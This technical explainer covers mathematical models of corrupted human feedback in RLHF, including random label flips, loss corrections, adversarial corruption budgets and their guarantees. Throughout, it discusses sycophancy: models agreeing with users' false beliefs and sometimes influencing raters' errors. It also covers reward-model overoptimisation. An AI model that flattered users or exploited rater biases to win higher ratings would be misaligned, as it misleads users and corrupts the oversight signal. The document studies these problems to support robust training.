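# Formal models of corrupted feedback, and how well they describe the ways language models sway their raters

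## How ratings train a language model, and how they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict text, which lets it continue a document but does not make it a reliable assistant. Developers therefore collect pairs of its answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. These people, called *raters*, may be paid annotators or ordinary users, and in some pipelines another AI system does the judging.

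Raters overlook errors, guess when they are tired, and can give a wrong verdict because an answer is persuasive. Since the 2010s, theorists have built mathematical models of such mistakes, many of which come with guarantees about how well training can still work. These guarantees depend on assumptions about raters, so a proof that covers careless mistakes may not apply when raters consistently favor flattery.

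### From comparisons to scores

Much of the present method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a formula.

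In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Training on these answers produced the *base policy*. A *policy* is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and the base policy is the model before any training on ratings. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into *comparisons*, choices of the better of two answers, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

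The next step turns comparisons into numbers. A *reward model* is a model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score r. To connect scores with choices, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A's score minus B's equals the log-odds that the rater prefers A, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Equal scores mean an even chance. If A's score is higher by 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

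Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. For the same reason, a rater's habit can affect the reward model only if it changes how the rater sees one answer relative to the other, rather than making both equally more appealing.

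Bradley–Terry also assumes that raters are interchangeable. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and the fitting procedure treats the remaining disagreement as chance variation around one shared set of scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that raters who disagree may want different things, in which case fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election. They identify the voting rule as the Borda count, because with unlimited comparisons the fitted scores rank answers by how often raters prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. Whether this rule combines preferences fairly is a separate problem from corruption, since two raters who both know all the facts can still differ.

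### From scores to a trained policy

Developers could now push the policy toward whatever scores highest. In practice they hold it back, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it has seen, and a policy that wanders far away can find nonsense with a high score. The standard goal is therefore to maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL(trained policy, base policy)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the *optimisation pressure*. The larger it is, the smaller the penalty for moving away from the base policy, relative to the score.

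This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as the starting point for their analysis:

trained probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × score)

Real training algorithms only approximate this formula, but it shows the effect of pressure clearly. Training adds β times the difference between two answers' scores to the log-odds between them. Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often and raters prefer one of them 52% of the time. Of these two answers, the trained policy gives the preferred one 60% of the time at β = 5 and 98% of the time at β = 50. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

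A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-N*, which draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. It requires no retraining, and N takes over the role of β. If no two answers tie, the probability that best-of-N returns a given answer is exactly the share of base-policy answers that score no higher than it, raised to the power N, minus the share that score strictly lower, also raised to the power N. This probability depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

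Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dispensed with the separate reward model: their method adjusts the policy itself until its probabilities, relative to those of the base policy, predict the recorded comparisons under Bradley–Terry. It aims at the same trained policy as the penalised method and learns from the same labels, errors included. (Their β is the weight on the penalty, the inverse of the β above.)

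### The good, the preferred and the predicted

It is easy to confuse what is good, what the rater thinks is good, and what the reward model predicts the rater will think. Training directly optimizes the language model only for the reward model's prediction.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gap between a reward model's predictions and its rater's judgements. They replaced the human rater with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they could check at any time. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, fitted smaller reward models to those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. The gold score at first rose and later fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept improving. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants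 that depend on the reward model. The labels always matched the gold model's scores, so optimisation can go bad without any corruption, merely because a reward model is an imperfect copy of its rater. The KL penalty did not prevent this either; in their reinforcement learning runs it acted much like stopping early, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, for a simplified model in which answer quality follows a bell curve, that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this law closely. Where data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a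 million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the amount of data, but only slowly.

The gap between what raters prefer and what is good is different, because collecting more comparisons from the same raters does not necessarily close it. If the raters share a mistaken preference, a larger dataset trains the reward model to match that preference more closely. The source of the gap depends on who the raters are. InstructGPT's contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users know what they wanted, but they often cannot tell whether the answer to their question is right.

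Formal models need a definite meaning for "good", and the natural one is the choice that the rater would make if fully informed and unswayed. That choice is the *true label*, and the choice recorded in the dataset is the *observed label*. *Corruption* is any process that makes observed labels differ from true ones. This definition leaves out cases in which even a fully informed rater would want something bad.

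### Three questions about the errors

Models of corruption differ in their assumptions about how many labels are wrong, whether the errors favour one kind of answer, and whether the errors depend on the policy being trained.

The usual measure of the amount of corruption is the *flip rate*, the share of labels that corruption reverses. Christiano and colleagues built a flip rate into their model because plain Bradley–Terry implies that people almost never err when one option is much better than the other. They assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of labels wrong even on the clearest pairs. Other theorists set a *corruption budget*, an upper limit on the labels that an adversary may alter, and let the adversary choose which. An overall rate can hide errors that are concentrated in a few prompts. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the prompts, an overall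 flip rate of 2% means a flip rate of 20% on those prompts.

Rating errors can also be *one-sided*, meaning that they consistently favour the same kind of answer. A distracted rater who clicks the wrong button helps good and bad answers alike, but a rater who enjoys agreement helps the agreeing answer every time, so the resulting errors do not average out. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this as the reason corrupted reward is a harder problem than noisy reward. The leading example in language models is *sycophancy*, endorsing a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unsound.

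How developers collect the data partly determines whether the errors depend on the policy. If raters label a fixed set of answers before training starts, the policy cannot change those labels. But developers often collect more comparisons later. Ouyang and colleagues collected some of theirs on answers from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning, and Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback during training stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Fresh comparisons keep the reward model close to the rater's judgments, but they also let the policy affect what the rater sees and therefore how the rater errs. Corruption is *agent-influenced* when its size or direction depends on what the trained system does.

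### A worked example without errors

A small example with invented numbers illustrates this. In 10% of prompts, the user states a false belief. One user, for instance, says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks why its builders made it so wide. The model can either correct the user or agree. The base policy agrees 30% of the time. An unswayed rater prefers the correcting answer 80% of the time, and β is 5.

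The remaining 20% of choices are also true labels, not corruption. An informed rater may sometimes prefer the agreeing answer because the correction is curt or hard to follow. The 80% figure is not far-fetched either, since two such raters, choosing independently, would agree on 68% of comparisons, not far below the 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% to 20% preference for correcting a false belief corresponds to a score gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Before training, the odds of agreeing rather than correcting are 3 to 7. If there are enough comparisons for the reward model to recover the score gap exactly, training multiplies these odds by exp(−5 × 1.386) = (1/4)⁵ = 1/1024. The new odds are 3 to 7,168, so the trained policy agrees with the false belief in 0.04% of false-belief prompts, or about one in 2,400. Across all prompts, the share of answers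 that endorse a false belief falls from 3% to 0.004%. With β = 1, the policy would still agree in 9.7% of false-belief prompts.

Best-of-N produces a similar result in a different way. It returns the agreeing answer only if all N draws are agreeing answers, which happens with probability 0.3 to the power N, or 0.02% for N = 7. This requires only a small change from the base policy. The KL divergence is 0.355 for N = 7 and stays below 0.357 for every N, because the base policy already gives the correcting answer 70% of the time. Many papers compute the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.09 here, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound.

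Best-of-N depends only on the order of the two scores, so it would do exactly as well if raters preferred the correction only 51% of the time. Penalised training also depends on the size of the preference, and at β = 5 it multiplies by five any change that corruption makes to the raters' log-odds.

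## Errors that fall at random

In the simplest model of bad labels, a rater judges each pair of answers correctly, but the dataset records the opposite choice with probability e. This probability is the same for every pair, regardless of the answers' content, and each flip is independent of the others. The only other requirement is that e be less than one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

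Misclicks and some software faults cause random errors. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) analysed how a learner can infer a rule from examples when some of their labels have been flipped at random. If rating errors are also random, a developer with enough comparisons can recover the true preferences without knowing which labels are wrong.

### Why random flips preserve the majority

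Suppose an unswayed rater would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. The dataset can show A as the winner in two ways: the rater chose A and no flip occurred, or the rater chose B and a flip did. Adding the two gives

observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

observed preference − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Random flips therefore pull every preference toward an even split, all by the same factor, and never past it. A developer who knows e can also undo the shrinkage:

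p = (observed preference − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the false-belief example, unswayed raters prefer the correcting answer 80% of the time. Suppose that 32% of the labels on those prompts flip at random. The share of labels favoring the correcting answer is then 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608. The score gap falls from 1.386 to log(0.608/0.392) = 0.439, and at β = 5 training divides the odds of agreeing by about 9 instead of 1,024. The trained policy agrees with the false belief in 4.6% of the prompts, which is over a hundred times the 0.04% under error-free labels but far below the base policy's 30%.

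The damage here has the same effect as too little training. Raising β to about 16 would bring the rate back to 0.04%, but it would also amplify every other error in the reward model. No matter how high β is, random flips cannot make the policy agree more often than it did before training. They don't affect best-of-N once there are enough comparisons to rank the two scores correctly.

The main drawback of random flips is that they require more data, because dividing by 1 − 2e to recover p also magnifies the sampling error. With 1,000 error-free comparisons of one pair, an estimate of the 80% figure is typically off by 1.3 percentage points. With 32% flips, it is typically off by 4.3 points. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a 1/(1 − 2e)-fold increase in error takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. That is about 1.6 times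 as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

Even training that ignores the flips can do well. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies DPO and several related methods on idealised data, in which prompts with opposite correct labels form well-separated clusters. It proves that the share of new pairs the model misorders stays near zero until e comes close to one half. The required gap between e and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) for N comparisons. When the clusters overlap more, the model needs many more comparisons.

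### Correcting the loss

A dataset for a language model rarely contains the same pair many times, so developers can't estimate p separately for each pair. They can instead build the correction into the *loss*, the number that training minimizes. For DPO and reward models, the loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. L(A, B) denotes the loss when the recorded choice is A over B.

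In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct a loss for random flips in any problem with two possible labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, carried the idea over to preference training. If A is the recorded winner, then

corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(A, B) − e L(B, A)] / (1 − 2e)

On average, the corrected loss on flipped data equals the ordinary loss on true labels. If a pair's true label is A, the dataset shows A with probability 1 − e, in which case the formula applies as written. It shows B with probability e, in which case A and B trade places in the formula. Averaging the two cases cancels the L(B, A) terms and leaves L(A, B) with the coefficient ((1 − e)² − e²)/(1 − 2e), which equals 1.

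Natarajan and colleagues let the two labels flip at different rates. In comparisons, the labels are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", and a rater may well tend to click on the first. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a single averaged flip rate describes such errors equally well. This is right if the order of the answers is random. If the stronger model's answer always comes first, the same tendency produces one-sided errors that favor that model.

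Chowdhury and colleagues call their method robust DPO, or rDPO, and give it a guarantee. It concerns *regret*, the amount by which the policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's. For policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on d features of an answer, up to normalisation, and for n comparisons, the regret is at most of the order of

(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d/n)

The base policy must also produce answers that vary in all of those features, because the policy cannot learn about a feature that never varies, however many labels there are. Setting e to zero gives a guarantee for ordinary DPO, so the flips again weaken the guarantee by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e).

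In their own test, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true labels, and flipped each label in 10,000 comparisons with probability 40%. Plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, as high as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94.

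Later tests on general assistants were less favourable. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate and trained a model of 3 billion parameters on two public datasets. At flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, it did about as well as plain DPO. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found a partial benefit with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They measured how often a judge, itself a reward model, preferred each trained policy's answers to those of a policy that DPO had trained on the original labels:

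| Training method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The form of the corrected loss suggests one reason why rDPO falls short. It equals the ordinary loss minus e/(1 − 2e) times the score gap in favour of the recorded winner. Once the model is confident, widening the gap barely reduces the ordinary loss, but the extra term keeps lowering the corrected loss at a constant rate. Across many similar pairs this does no harm, because true and flipped labels pull in opposite directions. But a large network can memorise single comparisons and lower the corrected loss without limit by widening every recorded gap, including the flipped ones. The proof avoids this by limiting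 the policy to d features and bounding its parameters.

### Methods that do not need the flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues replace the logarithmic loss with a *symmetric* one, in which the losses for a score gap and its opposite always add up to a constant K. Averaged over random flips, this loss equals (1 − 2e) times the clean loss plus eK. The same scores therefore minimise both losses, and the developer need not know e. But the method recovers only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps. They proved that the correct order is enough for the trained policy to earn more true reward than the base policy. With 40% flips on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated answers, the method's win rate against reference answers was 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for DPO.

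The last two methods in the table treat comparisons individually. The one in *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1 and lowers it when the model strongly contradicts the label. Both held steady as flips increased, but the measurements do not show that they had found the wrong labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO did better, but at a 10% flip rate only 26% of its total correction fell on flipped pairs. Both methods also beat DPO with no added flips, so part of their advantage comes from something else, perhaps errors already in the dataset.

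### When the flip rate varies from pair to pair

The flip rate is unlikely to be the same for all pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Human Preferences Flip* that long or convoluted answers strain a rater's attention, and Nishimori and colleagues expect more mistakes when two answers are similar. A more realistic model gives each pair its own flip rate, which must stay below one half and must not depend on which answer in the pair is better.

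*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that when the flip rate e varies between pairs, the shrinkage formula still holds for each pair with its own e, so the majority choice on every pair remains right. Any method that learns to predict the observed majority therefore also learns the true one. Its excess error rate on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2e) times its excess on observed labels, where e is now the highest flip rate of any pair.

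Ordinary variation between raters has the same form if we count every choice of the lower-scoring answer as a flip, since flips are then most common when the scores are close. Aouad and colleagues tested this case by drawing labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of their 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. True reward still followed the same growth law, though the fit was slightly looser, and they suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

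Random flips change the observed size of a preference. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour A, the true figure may be 70% with no flips or 90% with a flip rate of 25%. A reward model has to fit all pairs with one score per answer, so flip rates that differ between pairs can even put answers in the wrong order. Suppose unswayed raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 88% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, which fits Bradley–Terry. If 30% of the labels flip on the A–C pair only, A's observed share against C drops to 66%. Averaged over its two opponents, A then wins 60.5% of comparisons and B wins 66.5%. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fitted scores follow these averages, so the reward model ranks B above A even though A still wins a majority against both B and C.

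Luo and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in simulations. They fitted a linear reward and measured the angle between its direction and that of the true reward. The average angle was 0.383 when labels were flipped at random and 0.591 when flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers. With true labels, the two set-ups gave almost equal angles, 0.150 and 0.153. The rDPO correction left the angle essentially unchanged in both cases, because correcting for a single flip rate can restore the length of a shrunken reward but can't change its direction.

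Xu and colleagues try to learn the pattern of flips along with the policy. They predict each pair's flip rate from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and the gap between their scores. This works in theory if the prediction is accurate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) goes further and gives each pair two flip rates, one for each possible true label. With two rates, the majority guarantee no longer holds. Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that a learner in this setting needs clean samples or strong assumptions about the data in addition to noisy labels.

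### Estimating the flip rate

The observed preference of 0.608 in the worked example could mean that raters favour the correction 80% of the time and 32% of labels flip, or that they favour it 60.8% of the time and no labels flip. No number of labels on that pair can show which is true. Angluin and Laird could estimate the noise rate knowing only that it was below one half, because in their setting a definite rule fixes every true label, so whatever the best rule fails to explain must be noise. That inference doesn't hold for human raters, who can disagree without any of them making an error.

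In practice, Natarajan and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues both choose e by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate it from the noisy data itself. They assume that a well-trained model gives flipped labels almost no probability, which is plausible for clear-cut pairs but false for close ones. Luo and colleagues calculated how hard it is to detect flips in close pairs. A judge who knows the true score gap exactly, considers a flip as likely as not, and sees a single label will be wrong about whether a flip occurred with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is 20% for the gap of 1.386 in the worked example.

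Published estimates of the noise rate vary widely. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, Im and Li cite reports of more than 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 39% for the same dataset, along with 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 48% for SHP. Many of the flagged labels are probably close calls or differences of opinion rather than random errors. If 48% were a true random flip rate, learning from SHP would take about 500 times as many comparisons as learning from clean labels.

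### What disagreement can and cannot show

Rater disagreement alone doesn't determine the rate of random error. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had one correct label and all disagreement came from random flips at a single rate, that rate would be about 16%, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. If the contractors made no errors and differed only on close calls, the rate would be zero.

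Raters also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in existing datasets, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The median rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in PluriHarms. This suggests carelessness more strongly than disagreement between people does, although similar prompts can still differ in ways that justify different scores.

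Much disagreement between people has causes other than error. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that raters with identical instructions may weigh safety against other values differently, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and differing interpretations as further causes. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know who gave each label and under what conditions. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes that public datasets do not reliably include rater identities and often lack records of how tasks reached raters.

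Agreement between raters does not show that their labels are right. If two raters each independently pick a given one of two answers with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and swapping a and 1 − a leaves this unchanged. Two raters who each prefer the flattering answer 80% of the time therefore agree as often as two who each prefer the correction 80% of the time.

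## A limited number of errors placed by an adversary

Random flips leave the majority right on every pair, but one-sided errors may not. To handle such errors, theorists can limit how many labels are wrong, a limit called the corruption budget, and assume that an adversary who wants training to fail chooses which ones. A method that works against this adversary also works against any other pattern of errors within the budget. The developer then needs to know only how many labels could be wrong, not whether raters misclick, get tired or enjoy flattery.

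This model covers much more than sabotage. Suppose raters like being agreed with, and when a prompt states a false belief, this lowers their chance of preferring the answer that corrects it from 80% to 48%. Their labels then look the same as those of unswayed raters after an adversary has reversed 32% of them, always in favour of agreeing. Any bias in the raters can be described as some number of reversed labels, and so can any error that the trained system itself provokes.

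### What the adversary may change

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed dataset of N comparisons. An attacker inspects the dataset and alters up to εN comparisons in any way, including the answers as well as the labels. Mandal and colleagues call this *Huber contamination*, after the statistician Peter Huber, although in Huber's original model chance decides which samples are bad and the adversary chooses only what they contain.

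In the *sparse-outlier* model of Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, the answers stay as they were, but each comparison gets its own extra term δ in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the dataset records A as the winner, then

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + δ)))

A large positive δ accounts for a rater who chose a much lower-scoring answer. All but s of the n comparisons have a δ of zero. In the other s, δ can take any value up to a fixed limit, so an adversary may choose those values.

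Other theorists let the adversary act while the system learns. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that sees a new situation in each of T rounds, offers two options and receives one label. The adversary can flip at most C labels. It sees both options and the rater's true choice before deciding whether to flip the label, so it never has to use a flip on a label that already favours the wrong answer. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend this set-up to tasks with several steps, where the rater compares each attempt, or *episode*, with a fixed reference attempt.

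### Guarantees for a fixed dataset

Most of these guarantees assume that an answer's true reward is a weighted sum of d numerical features. Mandal and colleagues fit the weights, keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons to which the fitted model gives the highest probability, fit the weights again to those, and repeat until the fit stops improving. If the data are less complete, they also consider every reward model that fits almost as well and look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one.

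How well this works depends on *coverage*, meaning how much the compared answers differ in the features that matter. The shortfall below is the gap in true reward between the target policy and the learned one:

| What the comparisons must cover | Shortfall grows as | Comparisons needed grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | almost ε | 1/ε² |
| The feature differences that the target policy produces | ε^(1/4) | 1/ε³ |
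| The same differences, and also the target policy's average features | √ε | 1/ε² |

"Almost ε" stands for ε × exp(√log(1/ε)). If the altered share falls from 1% to 0.01%, the bound falls about 41-fold in the first row, 3-fold in the second and 10-fold in the third. All three bounds also grow with the number of features and the number of steps in the task, though a single answer to a prompt counts as one step.

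Full coverage is a demanding condition. Mandal and colleagues measure it by ξ, which reflects how much the compared answers vary in the least-covered combination of features, and their theorem requires ξ to be at least five times the altered share ε. Without some such condition, an adversary could alter every comparison that bears on a rare feature. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, the squared difference between two answers is at most 4. This variation is spread across d directions, so ξ cannot exceed 4/d, and the theorem applies only if ε is at most 0.8/d. With 3.2% of comparisons altered, the theorem covers at most 25 features. With 384 features, a common size for a small text encoder, it covers an altered share of at most 0.2%.

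In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) ask whether the dependence on ε gets worse when several agents with different preferences learn from the same dataset. They measure the shortfall as the total that agents could gain if each changed its policy while the others kept theirs. For n agents, the bound on this shortfall grows as n times almost ε under full coverage, and as n√ε if the data cover only one equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent would gain by departing on its own) and each agent's departures from it. More agents therefore raise the bound without changing the powers of ε. They also note that earlier work had shown that no method can improve on a shortfall proportional to ε, so a larger dataset with the same share of altered comparisons does not remove the shortfall.

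### Outliers and trimming

The error in the sparse-outlier model can vanish, but only if outliers become rarer as the dataset grows. Bukharin and colleagues choose the scores and the δs together, minimising the average over all comparisons of

−log P(recorded choice) + λ|δ|

The penalty λ keeps most δs at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the scores, a positive δ absorbs part of the contradiction, which limits that comparison's pull on the reward model to λ. In the ordinary fit, the pull can approach 1. For a finite set of prompts and answers, their theorem bounds the average squared error in the score gaps by a constant times

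(4s + C₀M) / n

where M is the number of prompt–answer combinations and C₀ is another constant. The bound shrinks to zero if s grows more slowly than n, for example if 1,000 outliers in a million comparisons become 10,000 in a hundred million. If outliers remain 1% of the data, it doesn't.

The theorem sets λ to 1, where the method cannot identify any outliers. Raising δ by one unit adds 1 to the penalty but lowers the first term by less than 1, so every δ stays at zero and the method reduces to the ordinary fit. The guarantee is therefore about plain reward models, which can tolerate a few outliers when measured by average error.

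Bukharin and colleagues used smaller values of λ in their experiments, small enough for the method to flag labels. They trained Llama-2 7B on public comparisons and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its answers with the starting model's. On dialogue, DPO with outlier detection beat the starting model 64.1% of the time, and plain DPO beat it 59.9% of the time. On summarisation, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. The method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels.

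Concentrated errors did more damage. In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues reversed the labels on the quarter of pairs whose true rewards differed most. Across three tasks, robots trained with the ordinary fit earned 8–21% of what they earned with the true reward, and those trained with outlier detection earned 16–26%.

Another defence removes the comparisons on which a flip could do the most harm. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features up to normalisation, flipping a label changes that comparison's contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. A developer can calculate this amount before training. The method removes the C comparisons for which this amount is largest, whether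 or not an attacker has flipped them. The paper also bounds how far the resulting policy can be from one trained by DPO on clean labels, provided training stays within a limited region. The bound holds for any set of up to C flips and accounts for both the flips that remain and the clean comparisons removed.

They tested it on 160,000 comparisons from SHP with 30% of the labels flipped. When the flips fell on exactly the comparisons that the method removes, the KL divergence from the clean-label policy was 0.018, compared with 0.155 for DPO. Against an attack that steered training toward a chosen policy, removal reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118 when both methods also had a penalty on large parameter changes. Under smaller attacks, the lost data and the added penalty sometimes did more harm than the flips. The guarantee no longer applies if the true number of flips exceeds C,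 which the developer must choose.

### Guarantees when the adversary acts during learning

Ni and Lai bound the regret over T episodes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, it is at most

(d/κ) × √(T/α) + dC / (κα)

The first term comes from learning from limited data and would be there without an adversary. The second comes from the adversary's flips, of which there are at most C. As before, d is the number of features. κ is the smallest slope, over all possible score gaps, of the curve that turns score gaps into choice probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, this slope is p(1 − p) for a pair on which raters prefer one option with probability p, so κ is 0.16 if the most lopsided preference is 80% to 20%. Very lopsided preferences make κ small and the bound large, because on such pairs even a big change in score barely changes the labels.

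The learner tries to maximize its average reward over the worst fraction α of episodes. If α is 0.1, that means the worst tenth of episodes, and if α is 1, the goal is the ordinary average reward.

To obtain the bound, Ni and Lai adapt a weighting rule from Di and colleagues. Before receiving each label, the algorithm calculates how uncertain its estimate still is for the features in which the two attempts differ. When this uncertainty is high, as it can be early on for a little-explored feature, one false label could move the estimate a long way, so the algorithm gives the comparison less weight. This caps the influence of every flip, and the algorithm widens its margin of error by C times the cap.

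In simulations with 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and α = 0.2, a learner that knew how actions lead to outcomes had an average total regret of 2,603 to 2,700 with the weights and 5,367 to 5,505 without them, depending on the type of attack. A learner that ignored the possibility of corruption sometimes had even lower regret, because its narrower margin of error led to less exploration. But with 80 flips, 1.3% of the labels, the true reward fell outside that margin in all ten trials.

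The developer must supply C here too. Di and colleagues show that if the true number of flips exceeds the chosen limit, the guaranteed regret can grow in proportion to T, which is no better than not learning at all. A higher limit is safer, but it raises the bound even if no flips occur. A limit of about √T does little to weaken the bound, since it makes the second term only as large as the first when α is 1. In a million rounds, that allows for 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels.

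### Errors that grow with the data

If raters make errors at a steady rate, C grows with the number of comparisons. Raters who get 3.2% of labels wrong make 3,200 errors in 100,000 comparisons and 32,000 in a million. If we write C as cT, where c is the share of wrong labels, the second term in Ni and Lai's bound becomes dcT/(κα), which grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The bound on regret per episode therefore never falls below dc/(κα), however long training lasts.

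For c = 3.2%, κ = 0.16 and α = 1, this floor is 0.2d. Ni and Lai also give a trivial cap, which holds for any learner because rewards are bounded. It is about 2.8 per episode when κ = 0.16. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corruption term alone therefore exceeds the cap when there are 14 features or more.

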